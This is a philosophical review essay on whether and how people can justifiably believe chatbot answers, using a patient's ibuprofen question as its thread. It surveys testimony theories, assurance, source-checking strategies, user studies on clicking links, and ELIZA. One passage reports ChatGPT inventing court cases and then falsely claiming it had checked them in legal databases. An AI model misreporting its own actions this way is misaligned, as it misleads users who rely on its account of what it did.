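Perhaps the user is reading an instrument, as a driver reads a fuel gauge. The petrol in the tank moves the needle, and the driver learns from experience that the two agree. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, reviews several theories of this kind and finds that none of them suits a chatbot. They were designed for needles and indicator lights, so they focus on whether the device and the observer's eyes are working and neglect what a sentence states.

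This objection seems weak by itself, because a thermometer that reads the temperature aloud is still a thermometer. The track record is a more serious problem. A driver has checked the fuel gauge by filling the tank many times, and the gauge measures only one thing. A chatbot's record is a much weaker guide to its reliability, for the reasons Wink gave.

Perhaps, then, she is accepting testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes the basic case, in which one person says something to another, who believes it. Most philosophers think only persons can testify. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three assumptions behind this view: a testifier intends to tell someone something, can be assessed as a rational and responsible agent, and is the kind of thing that can be trusted. Chatbots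 seem to meet none of these conditions. Freiman quotes Sanford Goldberg's remark that if a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the computer, but not the computer itself.

Even so, a belief can be reasonable without resting on testimony. Elizabeth Fricker (not the Fricker of *Group Testimony?*) calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements when no one is. Yet she holds that a traveller who discovers this still has her reason for believing the announcement. That is surely right about trains, but the case for believing a chatbot is weaker. A railway company sets up its announcements to match its trains, whereas nobody has matched a chatbot's sentence about weekly ibuprofen to anything in that way.

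Freiman rejects the idea that the people who wrote the training text are testifying to a chatbot's user, although Farrell and Shalizi say that the user is really dealing with those people. The writers did not intend their words as testimony to whoever might later read a model's output, and calling the model itself a collective knower is like saying that "Google knows". Talk of group testimony also draws attention away from the companies and engineers who built the system. The point about intention is especially strong where the chatbot composes something new, since a stranger who once posted about sore knees was not telling anyone about the patient's Sundays.

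*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that a language model is built from people's testimony but lacks the standing of someone who testifies. The paper also predicts that training will tend to preserve the general patterns of a practice better than the identity of a source or the facts that would count against a claim. If so, a model will reproduce the usual phrasing of drug advice more reliably than who gave the advice and when it stops applying.

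Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief. Such a belief comes from a nonhuman source, like a gauge reading, but it arrives in sentences, like testimony. The 2024 paper adds the term "AI-testimony" for statements that a machine generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that seem to the hearer similar to a human's.

These definitions describe the situation accurately, but they don't help the patient much. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) calls the new category a rough sketch and notes that Freiman never says when such a belief would be justified. Bell (2026) is also doubtful. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, he proposes treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists reason with a model they know to be inexact. Someone choosing between two chatbots could then use what philosophers have worked out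 about choosing between two experts, provided chatbots and experts are alike in the relevant ways. This seems more useful than a new label, though it is hard to know where the likeness fails.

### Taking an answer at face value, or not

Iizuka suggests looking at what the user does with an answer instead of what the chatbot is. A user who reads "p" and believes p regards the chatbot as a testifier, while one who reads "p" and infers something else from it regards the chatbot as an instrument.

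When users take answers at face value, the result depends partly on how well they can filter them. Iizuka gives a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that a statement from the chatbot is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The user then accepts true statements with probability *ab* and false ones with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). So the probability that a statement is true, given that the user believes it, is

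*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

With a mediocre chatbot (*a* = 0.6) and a discerning user (*b* = 0.9), this comes to about 93%. If the user can only guess (*b* = 0.5), it falls to 60%, the chatbot's own rate. People tend to look up things they don't know much about, so their filters are probably weakest where they most need them. Iizuka also grants that nobody yet knows whether an AI's false statements have signs that people can detect.

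Iizuka uses the example of a clock to show how someone can learn from answers without taking them at face value. The owner keeps the clock ten minutes fast, so when it reads 1:55, she correctly concludes that it is about 1:45. This works because the error is stable. She could not learn the time from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. Iizuka found similar quirks when translating philosophy into Japanese with ChatGPT. It often translated the technical term "defeat" with the everyday word for losing, and a user who knows this can put in the right word. Treating a person's words this way could be disrespectful, but it is harmless with a chatbot, and millions of users can compare notes on its quirks.

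People really do this, and one user can do both within a single conversation. But it works best for people who already have some expertise. Iizuka could spot the bad translations because he knew the right ones. The patient doesn't know of any regular error in advice about ibuprofen that she could correct for, so she has to take the answer at face value or disregard it. Her attitude toward the chatbot also can't make anyone responsible for its answers.

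### Make-believe

Many theories of language imply that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because there are no intentions behind it. Yet people regularly read it as meaningful. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks it implausible that they are all deluded and suggests that they are playing make-believe. When Siri produces the words "the film is on at 8pm", the user imagines that a character called Siri has said so.

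Mallory takes this account of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton. An object can serve as a prop in a game whatever its maker intended. An actor playing Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana, and the audience would know to imagine a dagger, even though nobody grew the banana for that purpose. Some games also teach us about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where to find it on a map, without believing that Italy is a boot.

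A pocket calculator shows how people can learn from such a game. We talk of asking it a question and getting an answer, although it only displays marks on a screen. We learn from it because the marks reliably match the results we would get by doing the sums carefully. Friends can play much the same game with a Ouija board, but they learn nothing from it because nothing connects its letters to the facts. How closely a chatbot resembles the calculator depends on its design and training data, and Mallory leaves that question to others.

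Mallory's account has the advantage of explaining why sensible people say "ChatGPT told me" without crediting it with a mind. Acting on a chatbot's answer, as the patient may by swallowing the tablet, doesn't decisively show that more than make-believe is involved, because we act on calculators' results too. A better objection is that the account is partly a claim about what users think, so it needs evidence from them. Mallory accepts that some people are mistaken, such as someone arguing on Twitter with a bot they take for a person. The argument is also weaker if, as Lederman and Mahowald suggest, a chatbot's sentences inherit meaning from human writing, because there is then less need for a pretence to supply it.

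In any case, playing the game doesn't settle what the patient should believe. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* notes, about a similar proposal, that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world. The patient can play along well and still not know whether the chatbot is as reliable as a calculator or no more reliable than a Ouija board.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

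To assert something is roughly to put it forward as true. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses the word more narrowly, for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes as it should, and argues that current language models can't do this. The argument relies on what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of what one's conversational partner is trying to achieve and to speak accordingly. It runs as follows:

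1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Current language models are incapable of it.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So current language models can't assert anything.

Most of the argument concerns the second step. Almotahari holds that if two people share a project and one shows the other discursive respect, the other owes it in return, since otherwise he would be taking advantage of her. Suppose a man asks a lost-looking stranger whether she needs help, and when she starts to explain, he says he was only curious and wishes her luck. He has treated her badly. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it no apology. If the chatbot had discursive respect for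 us, we would owe it the same, and we plainly don't, so it has none.

Almotahari replies to three objections. Many people feel they should be polite to chatbots, but some video-game players also feel uneasy about hurting a virtual dog, even though they know it isn't a dog. Very young children say things without being fully cooperative speakers, but adults manage these conversations for them, and the children pass on knowledge in a different way. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari answers that passengers learn it in different ways, because only the employee is cooperating with them.

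Even if we owe a chatbot nothing, it doesn't clearly follow that the chatbot has no respect for us. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots nothing because nobody can hurt them by making them feel small. But discursive respect was defined as a disposition to serve the other person's purpose in the conversation, and something that can't be hurt might still have that disposition. If so, closing the tab could be harmless even if the chatbot is disposed to get things right for the user. Almotahari could reply that something that can't be hurt can't really have respect, but then the conclusion seems to depend mostly on how respect is defined.

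Almotahari also doubts that models understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, because part of understanding this is knowing how truth should govern what one asserts. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that a sentence such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd even though it could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined language models' judgments about what an imagined speaker called Robin may say in 12 situations. The rule that she may say anything true best fitted the judgments of only one model, K2 7B running without step-by-step reasoning. The other models ruled out some true sentences. So models have picked up more about the norms of assertion than Almotahari's argument might lead one to expect, though knowing what Robin may say isn't the same as following those norms oneself.

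In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) replace dignity with accountability as a condition for assertion. They argue that an asserter must produce output whose function is to describe things, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. *Chatting with Bots* proposes a middle position and classes chatbots as "proto-assertors".

If Almotahari is right, the patient may still learn from the chatbot through reliable signals, roughly as macaques learn from each other's calls. But she then needs evidence that the signals are reliable, and can't assume the chatbot is a cooperative speaker who wants to get things right for her.

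### Who could take responsibility for the answer

On the assurance theory of testimony, someone who tells you that it is raining not only gives you information but also takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a reason to believe her. An article in The Conversation explains the idea through the difference between trust and reliance. You may feel betrayed if Roxy promises to water your tulips and carelessly lets them die, but you can only be disappointed if an automatic sprinkler fails. The theory also explains why you might feel let down by someone who correctly told you that it was raining but was only guessing, since she vouched for something she didn't know.

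If this is how testimony works, someone has to give the guarantee, and a chatbot is a poor candidate. It can produce the sentence "You're right, I was mistaken", but Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that this only has the form of an apology, because there are reasons to think chatbots aren't the kind of agents that can apologise. A pharmacist who admits an error has put his reputation at risk and may be more careful next time, whereas a chatbot loses nothing by admitting one and may give the next patient the same wrong answer.

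The company is a better candidate, since it can pay damages and repair its product. Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, much as a firm uses a spokesperson. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) adds that a person or organisation must authorise or adopt the output. A clinic whose website chatbot describes its own services comes close to this, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German court has held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's statements to customers. But with a general-purpose chatbot, nobody at the company has seen the sentence about weekly ibuprofen, and OpenAI warned early users of ChatGPT that its output might be "inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading", which is close to the opposite of an assurance.

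Making the company liable might not be enough anyway. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* questions the common practice of assigning responsibility for a chatbot's words to its owner, because the commitments that people take on in speech are commitments to one another. On this view, liability could give the patient someone to sue even though no one had told her anything. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* also points out that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't supply the grounds for it. Even if a company guaranteed every answer and paid for every mistake, the patient would still want to know whether the tablet was safe.

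For now, nobody seems to give an assurance for most answers from a general-purpose chatbot. How much this matters depends on which theory of testimony is correct. Reductionists hold that we are justified in believing a speaker only if we have reasons to think her reliable, so for them the difference between a chatbot and a stranger is one of degree. Non-reductionists hold that we may believe what we are told unless we have a reason not to, so they have to decide whether this default covers machines. Of these theories, only the assurance theory implies that the absence of a responsible speaker removes the reason for belief that testimony normally gives. Even then, the patient could rely on the chatbot as she relies on a sprinkler.

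She can also get the assurance from someone else. If she shows the answer to a pharmacist and he says "Yes, that's right for you", he has told her so, and it no longer matters much who or what wrote the answer.

### Treating the chatbot as an informant, except about itself

Petruzella says people commonly treat chatbots as informants, whatever chatbots actually are. They argue with chatbots, which they wouldn't do with a thermometer, and they accept corrections from them, expect them to be consistent and get annoyed when they are evasive. His evidence is mostly introspection and the design of the products, which are built to apologise and to speak in the first person. He doesn't claim it is social science, and he accepts that some careful users treat every output as data to be checked.

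People stop treating a chatbot as an informant when it describes its own feelings. They consider whether the date is right when it writes that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, but when it writes that it finds a question interesting, they say it is only producing words. The usual explanation is that the model learned such phrases from human text, but it learned about Hastings the same way. Petruzella also notices that people often accept a chatbot's statement that it has no feelings while dismissing a statement that it has them, although training could have produced either. He suspects that people stop treating the chatbot as an informant when doing so might create moral obligations, and argues that this is prejudgment rather than caution.

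The best objection is that a chatbot's statements about Hastings and its statements about its own feelings have different histories. Historians examined the evidence about Hastings and wrote down what they found, and the model learned from their writing. Petruzella calls this a "warrant-conferring pipeline", meaning a route by which the original evidence can support the final sentence. A chatbot's statements about its own feelings have no such support, because the training text describes human feelings and could give the model the vocabulary but no knowledge of its own states.

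Petruzella agrees that the difference is real but thinks it settles less than it seems to. People's reports of their own pain don't come through an outside pipeline either, and we accept them. Someone could reply that other people are built like us, but they would then have to say which similarities matter and whether a machine could ever have them. He also argues that we trust chatbots on history mainly because we can check their answers, not because anyone has traced the pipeline.

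The objection seems strong enough to justify treating the two kinds of statement differently, but not to justify believing denials while dismissing affirmations. Its distinction also doesn't exactly match the one between facts and feelings. A chatbot's sentence about weekly ibuprofen may have no pipeline of its own, if nobody had studied the question or written about it. And some self-reports matter a great deal to someone looking things up. If a chatbot writes "I'm fairly sure" or "I based this on NHS guidance", it is describing itself, and the patient may be tempted to believe it as she would a pharmacist. Petruzella notes that researchers take statements of uncertainty seriously because they can compare them with how often the answers turn out right.

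Petruzella's argument counts against believing a chatbot about medicine because it sounds like someone while dismissing what it writes about itself because it is only a program. He says that treating all its output as data would be as consistent as treating it as an informant about everything, so his argument leaves the patient free to choose either.

### The reference interview

Even if nobody is telling the patient anything, talking to a chatbot could still differ from reading in the way a librarian's reference interview does. Librarians learn this technique because people often ask for something other than what they want. Rundle gives the examples of a reader who asks for books on Spain but wants to understand the influenza pandemic of 1918–20, and one who asks for Charles Dickens but needs an introduction to Charles Darwin. Some readers are embarrassed or don't want to be a bother, and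 others know too little about the subject to ask a clear question. The librarian asks gentle questions until it is clear what they need.

Asking these questions can change what someone learns, even though the asker makes no claim. A librarian who asks "Is it the novelist you're after?" has said nothing about Dickens or Darwin, but the reader may go home with a different book as a result. In the Scottish pharmacy script, the assistant's question about other medicines had a similar effect.

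Rundle thinks chatbots can't do this job, because they guess what the person wants and answer at once. This criticism fits AI summaries better than chatbots, which can ask whether the patient has kidney trouble or takes a diuretic. A printed flowchart can include those questions too, but a chatbot can also ask about something the patient has just mentioned, such as the walk on Sundays.

The patient should still be careful about what she concludes from a chatbot's questions. If a pharmacist asks about her kidneys but not her diet, she can reasonably infer that her diet doesn't matter much, because his job is to ask about whatever does. She can't infer this when a chatbot doesn't ask about her diet, because although her answers will probably affect its reply, nobody has taken responsibility for asking her everything relevant.

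Talking to a chatbot may also change how a user thinks about her own problem. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, denies that chatbots are proper communicative agents but argues that they gradually reshape the language people use to assess their own needs and wants. After ten minutes with a chatbot, a patient who began by asking about her sore knees may ask her pharmacist about "intermittent NSAID use".

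## Whether the answer can be checked

Even if nobody vouches for the sentence about weekly ibuprofen, the patient may be able to check it herself. People have ways of deciding which claims by strangers online to believe. The philosopher P. D. Magnus has asked whether these methods still work on new kinds of sources, first Wikipedia and later chatbots.

### Five ways of judging a claim online

Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, lists five strategies for checking claims: authority, plausible style, plausible content, calibration and sampling. Wikipedia weakens all of them to some extent. *On trusting chatbots*, also by Magnus, goes through the same list and argues that chatbots do worse. Its examples come mostly from 2023, before chatbots routinely searched the web and gave links, so some of its arguments apply to current chatbots better than others.

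Readers who rely on authority believe a claim because of who makes it. The *New York Times* website has whatever authority the newspaper has. Wikipedia as a whole has much less, because its quality varies widely. When the journal *Nature* had reviewers check science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*, they found an average of 3.9 errors per Wikipedia article and 3.0 per *Britannica* article. Wikipedia had more articles with no errors, but also the two worst. Magnus therefore compares "claims in Wikipedia" to "claims made in New York" rather than to claims made in the *New York Times*.

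Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it models only how people write about the world and produces sentences without regard to whether they are true. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. A chatbot with web search can now look for the cases and provide links that let the lawyer look too. If it links to an NHS page, a patient can rely on the NHS's authority for what is on that page, but not for the rest of the reply. Computer-checked proofs are an exception to Magnus's more general claim, because people can accept them without trusting their source.

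Plausible style is useful evidence of knowledge because people usually learn the idiom of a subject along with its content. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. Wikipedia weakens this connection, since volunteers often tidy an article's prose without checking its facts. A language model breaks it, because training makes its text resemble expert writing whether or not the content is right. Web search doesn't restore the connection, since the model writes in the same fluent style whether it has retrieved a regulator's page or an anonymous post, so Magnus's argument still fully applies here.

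Readers can also reject a claim because its content is absurd, such as the claim that Idaho potato farmers arranged the death of Princess Diana. Passing this test is weaker evidence, especially where someone has already removed the absurd claims. Magnus gives a simplified example in which nine in ten of the claims people add to an encyclopedia are false, and editors delete 95% of the false ones and none of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 true and 45 false ones remain, so nearly a third of what is left is false, even though all of it looks plausible.

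Something similar may be happening with chatbots. In 2023 ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who has never heard of the thesis can see that this is wrong, because two of the names don't match. As developers eliminate such obvious errors, users lose a warning sign, and the remaining errors are hard to see.

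Calibration means testing a source on what one already knows, then trusting it a little further. This works only if the source is still reliable slightly beyond the reader's own knowledge. Wikipedia may not be, because many readers know roughly the same few things about black holes and will have corrected the article only on those points. Magnus found a similar problem with ChatGPT, which could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well but then made up an account of the related but obscure James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. Web search probably helps, since a chatbot can find the few papers that discuss the thesis. But its reliability then depends partly on which pages it finds, and a good answer to one question is weak evidence that it will find good pages for the next.

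Sampling means consulting several sources and believing what they agree on, as when a patient asks for a second opinion. It fails if the sources copy each other, and many websites copy Wikipedia. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. He also wonders why anyone who plans to consult traditional sources as well would bother with a chatbot. This doubt seems hasty, because a chatbot can be a convenient way to find those sources. Magnus recommended using Wikipedia this way in 2009.

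Wikipedia partly made up for its weaknesses with new ways of checking. Readers can see an article's history and its editors' arguments, and they benefit from each other's corrections. When Magnus planted 28 false statements in biographies of philosophers, editors removed or flagged 10 of them within 48 hours. Other readers can't correct a chatbot's reply to a patient, because only the patient reads it. A company may stop its chatbot from repeating an answer that caused a public scandal, but Magnus points out that outsiders can't tell whether the company improved the system or only patched that answer.

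### A single answer or a list of sources

In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) argue that a list of results shows people what kinds of sources exist, and that a single answer hides this. They were responding to proposals, mainly from Google, for search systems in which a language model would answer questions directly, as an expert might.

One of their examples is a tenant who asks who can help her avoid eviction. The relevant websites belong to state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and some predatory organisations. A model might blend several of these into one paragraph. With a list, the tenant sees the organisations' names and can start to work out how they differ, even if she didn't know beforehand that they did.

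Another example is someone in the United States who wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse and doesn't realise that it depends on their hospital or insurer. Many web pages invite "you" to call at any time, but "you" means one provider's patients. In a list of results, the web addresses would show which provider each number belongs to. A friend of Bender's waited on hold for a long time to reach a nurse who couldn't help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan, according to the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022). Bender said that a website with plain links would have made the different plans "quickly identifiable".

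Shah and Bender also worry that a direct answer sounds final. In 2021, Google's search engine answered a question about the ugliest language in India with "Kannada", which some 40 million people speak, when it should have challenged the question. It had displayed a snippet of text from a web page, so the problem comes from giving one answer instead of several, and it affects AI summaries and older search features as well as chatbots.

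The argument about the nurse has weakened, since a chatbot can ask which insurer the person has or list the numbers for several plans. The argument about eviction holds up better. A tenant who doesn't know that some organisations prey on people in her position is unlikely to ask the chatbot to separate them from the rest. But she may not recognise them in a list either. Shah and Bender say it is clearly insufficient for search engines to show misinformation alongside credible sources, and they want tools that help people tell sources apart.

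Chatbots now give users a list of links along with the answer. This meets Shah and Bender's objection only if the links support the answer and people open them.

### How good the links are, and who opens them

Shah and Bender warned that nothing in the design of such a system guarantees that the text it generates reliably matches the page it cites. Later evidence is mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier evaluation by Liu and others, which found frequent inaccurate citations and unsupported statements in popular AI search engines. When Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran their own tests in summer 2024, ChatGPT gave no sources for their questions even with browsing switched on. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave sources that were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate.

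In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sometimes produced links that didn't work. They also cite an August 2025 audit by the company NewsGuard as evidence that chatbots still give wrong answers after searching the web. These findings don't establish an error rate, and they mostly concern models that companies have since replaced.

Real, relevant links can still mislead. Suppose a chatbot reassures the patient about weekly ibuprofen and links to the NHS page on lisinopril. That page supports the warning, but it doesn't support the reassurance because it doesn't cover how often people take ibuprofen. The patient will find this out only if she opens the link.

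Most people in experiments don't check the answer. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, each participant saw four answers with links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Yazan and colleagues instructed a chatbot to give links and recorded which pages participants visited while using it. Excluding AI tools, only 1% of the pages participants opened were ones the chatbot had linked to.

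Making links easier to see may not be enough to get people to open them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 Americans each use a chatbot with web search to write a short essay on a controversial topic, such as universal health care. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five designs. Four showed sources, either in a list that users had to unfold, in cards that appeared when the pointer rested on a citation, in a full list below each reply, or in a sidebar next to the text. The fifth showed none. Participants moved their pointers over sources about 25 times per person with the sidebar or the full list, compared with about four or five times with the other two. But in every design they clicked on sources less than once on average, ranging from 0.32 to 0.85 clicks per person over a conversation of at least four turns.

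Even so, participants who saw the sidebar or the full list reported learning less than those who saw no sources. This difference shrank as the number of citations grew and, by the study's fitted estimates, disappeared at around 25. The sidebar also shifted people's opinions further towards agreeing with the claim they were writing about. If this result is right, links can persuade people who haven't read the linked sources. But the result is one of many comparisons in the study and is only just statistically significant, so it needs repeating.

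These were paid volunteers with little at stake. A patient worried about her kidneys may be more willing to click. Click rates also undercount checking, because some people prefer to run their own search.

### What happens when people can check

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In 13 cases ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants paid attention to whether ChatGPT's answer came with an explanation, whether it came with sources, and whether its statements contradicted each other.

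The main experiment tested these features on 308 people. Each answered eight questions, all with two possible answers, with the help of prepared replies from an imaginary chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The replies came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The researchers took the questions from children's books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had got right. Participants could click on Theta's links but were asked not to search for themselves. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

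| What came with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation only | 78% | 83% |
| Links only | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. But chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the last row is closest to ordinary use. In that row, people still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers. Links also made participants more confident when Theta was wrong, although most participants never opened one.

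When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Even with mostly accurate sources open, people usually stayed with the wrong answer. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the 13-point gap may exist because more careful participants were more likely to click.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when it was consistent). One wrong reply put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference could be partly due to those particular questions.

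A chatbot can also contradict itself from one reply to the next. In the think-aloud study, ChatGPT first dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, asked three more rounds of questions and got the right answer. Such inconsistency is useful to someone who wants to check a source. Plato's Socrates complained that a text always says the same thing, and a misprint in a drug handbook does look the same however often a patient rereads it. If she asks a chatbot that is guessing, its answer may change when she asks again, which would show her that it is unreliable. But if it makes the same mistake every time, asking again will only reassure her.

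Yazan and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by letting people look anywhere they liked. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three of them. Half the participants got a neutral chatbot, and the other half got a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

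Checking was mostly a personal habit. For all six questions, 82 participants opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots checked less. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked, though many said afterwards that they had checked when an answer sounded wrong.

People who opened more web pages did not get more answers right either. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had picked the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites call it the first. Someone who searched quickly could easily find a page that confirmed the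 chatbot's mistake.

People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right, but a given person did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. People who like to compare chatbots may simply be better at this sort of task, in which case their higher scores don't count against Magnus's view that asking several chatbots adds little.

Other things being equal, the warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, but it didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers. This is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Few participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained how they decided what to trust.

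### Why warning signs can matter more than the error rate

People can't check every answer, so it matters a lot which ones they check. Suppose someone gets 1,000 answers from a source, 80 of them wrong, and has time to check 100. If checking a wrong answer always reveals the error, and she picks the 100 at random, she can expect to catch 8 errors and miss 72.

Now suppose half of the wrong answers show a visible sign of error, such as a contradiction or an odd style, and no right answer does. If she checks the suspicious answers first, she catches 40 errors with 40 checks. With her other 60 checks, made at random, she catches two or three more. She misses about 37 errors, roughly half as many as before, although the source is no more accurate.

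A more accurate source can therefore leave her with more undetected errors. If a new source makes only 50 errors but she can't tell which answers contain them, 100 random checks will catch 5 and leave 45 undetected. She missed fewer with the old source, even though it made 80. The new source would have to make at most about 42 errors for her to miss no more than before.

In practice, some right answers show warning signs too. If 160 of them did, she would have 200 suspicious answers, and checking 100 of those would catch about 20 errors. That is half as many as before, but still much more than 8.

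Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study checked almost at random, about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The researchers chose questions with well-hidden traps, so people may do better with ordinary mistakes. But developers also find ordinary mistakes easiest to fix. The researchers first planned to use questions that chatbots with web search were known to have answered badly, but newer models got most of those right, so the researchers had to write most of the questions themselves.

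This gives critics of the tool view a reasonable argument. A reader may infer something from good writing on a web page, but much less from good writing in a chatbot's reply. Wikipedia had already weakened that inference, however, so the difference is one of degree. The warning signs on the web are also easy to overrate. Magnus cites a study by Frické and Fallis in which many of the features that guides tell readers to look for were poor indicators of accuracy. On the questions they tested, university websites were no more reliable than commercial ones. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others in which people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them.

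The patient can find some of the missing signs by checking which sentences have links. If the chatbot's warning about kidneys has a link but its sentence about once a week has none, or links to a page that never mentions frequency, the sentence about once a week is the one to check with a pharmacist.

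## Why people credit fluent systems with understanding

People credited a conversational program with understanding long before such programs could look anything up. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, which replied to whatever its user typed. Its best-known script imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions.

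### ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program looks up each word in a small dictionary of keywords, which held about 50 entries at its largest. "You" is a keyword, and one of the patterns stored under it is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The pattern divides the sentence into four parts:

1. It seems that
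2. you
3. hate
4. me

To form the reply, the program uses a second rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). It replaces the 3 with the third part of the sentence and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It doesn't use the meaning of "hate". If someone typed "It seems that you blicket me", the same two rules would produce "What makes you think I blicket you".

ELIZA ranked some keywords above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", it ranked "everybody" above "I", because people who say "everybody" often have somebody in particular in mind. It could then reply with "Who in particular are you thinking of?" When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a stock remark such as "Please go on", or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

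Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient says she went for a long boat ride and her psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", she doesn't conclude that he has never heard of boats. She assumes he has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and Weizenbaum thought most of the program's apparent understanding came from them.

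Weizenbaum reports that some people who used ELIZA were "very hard to convince" that it was not human. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) writes that his secretary had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation*, he describes the effect of even brief contact with the program as "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

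The story about the secretary is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Perhaps she didn't want her employer to read what she was typing. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, but we don't infer that they think the diary understands them. The users who refused to believe that ELIZA was a program are better evidence of a mistake, but Weizenbaum doesn't say how many there were. He also told people to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and noticed that the replies quickly got worse when anyone stopped pretending.

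### Belief or habit

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, found that people apply social rules to ordinary computers. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on another one or on paper, much as people judge a colleague more kindly to his face. Yet they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine.

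Nass and Youngme Moon later argued that this was habit. People learn early to be polite to whatever talks to them, and a machine that uses words and takes turns can trigger the habit even if nobody believes it has feelings. Other researchers suspect an unconscious belief. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) describes people as treating computers as social actors without realising that they perceive them as human-like. The politeness experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because under both, people would be polite to the computer and deny thinking of it as human-like.

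Habit explains a later finding somewhat better. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems, even though the users said these systems had none. They did so most reliably when the system used language and responded to what they had just said. Similarly, a driver can say that her car "doesn't want to start" without believing that it has wants.

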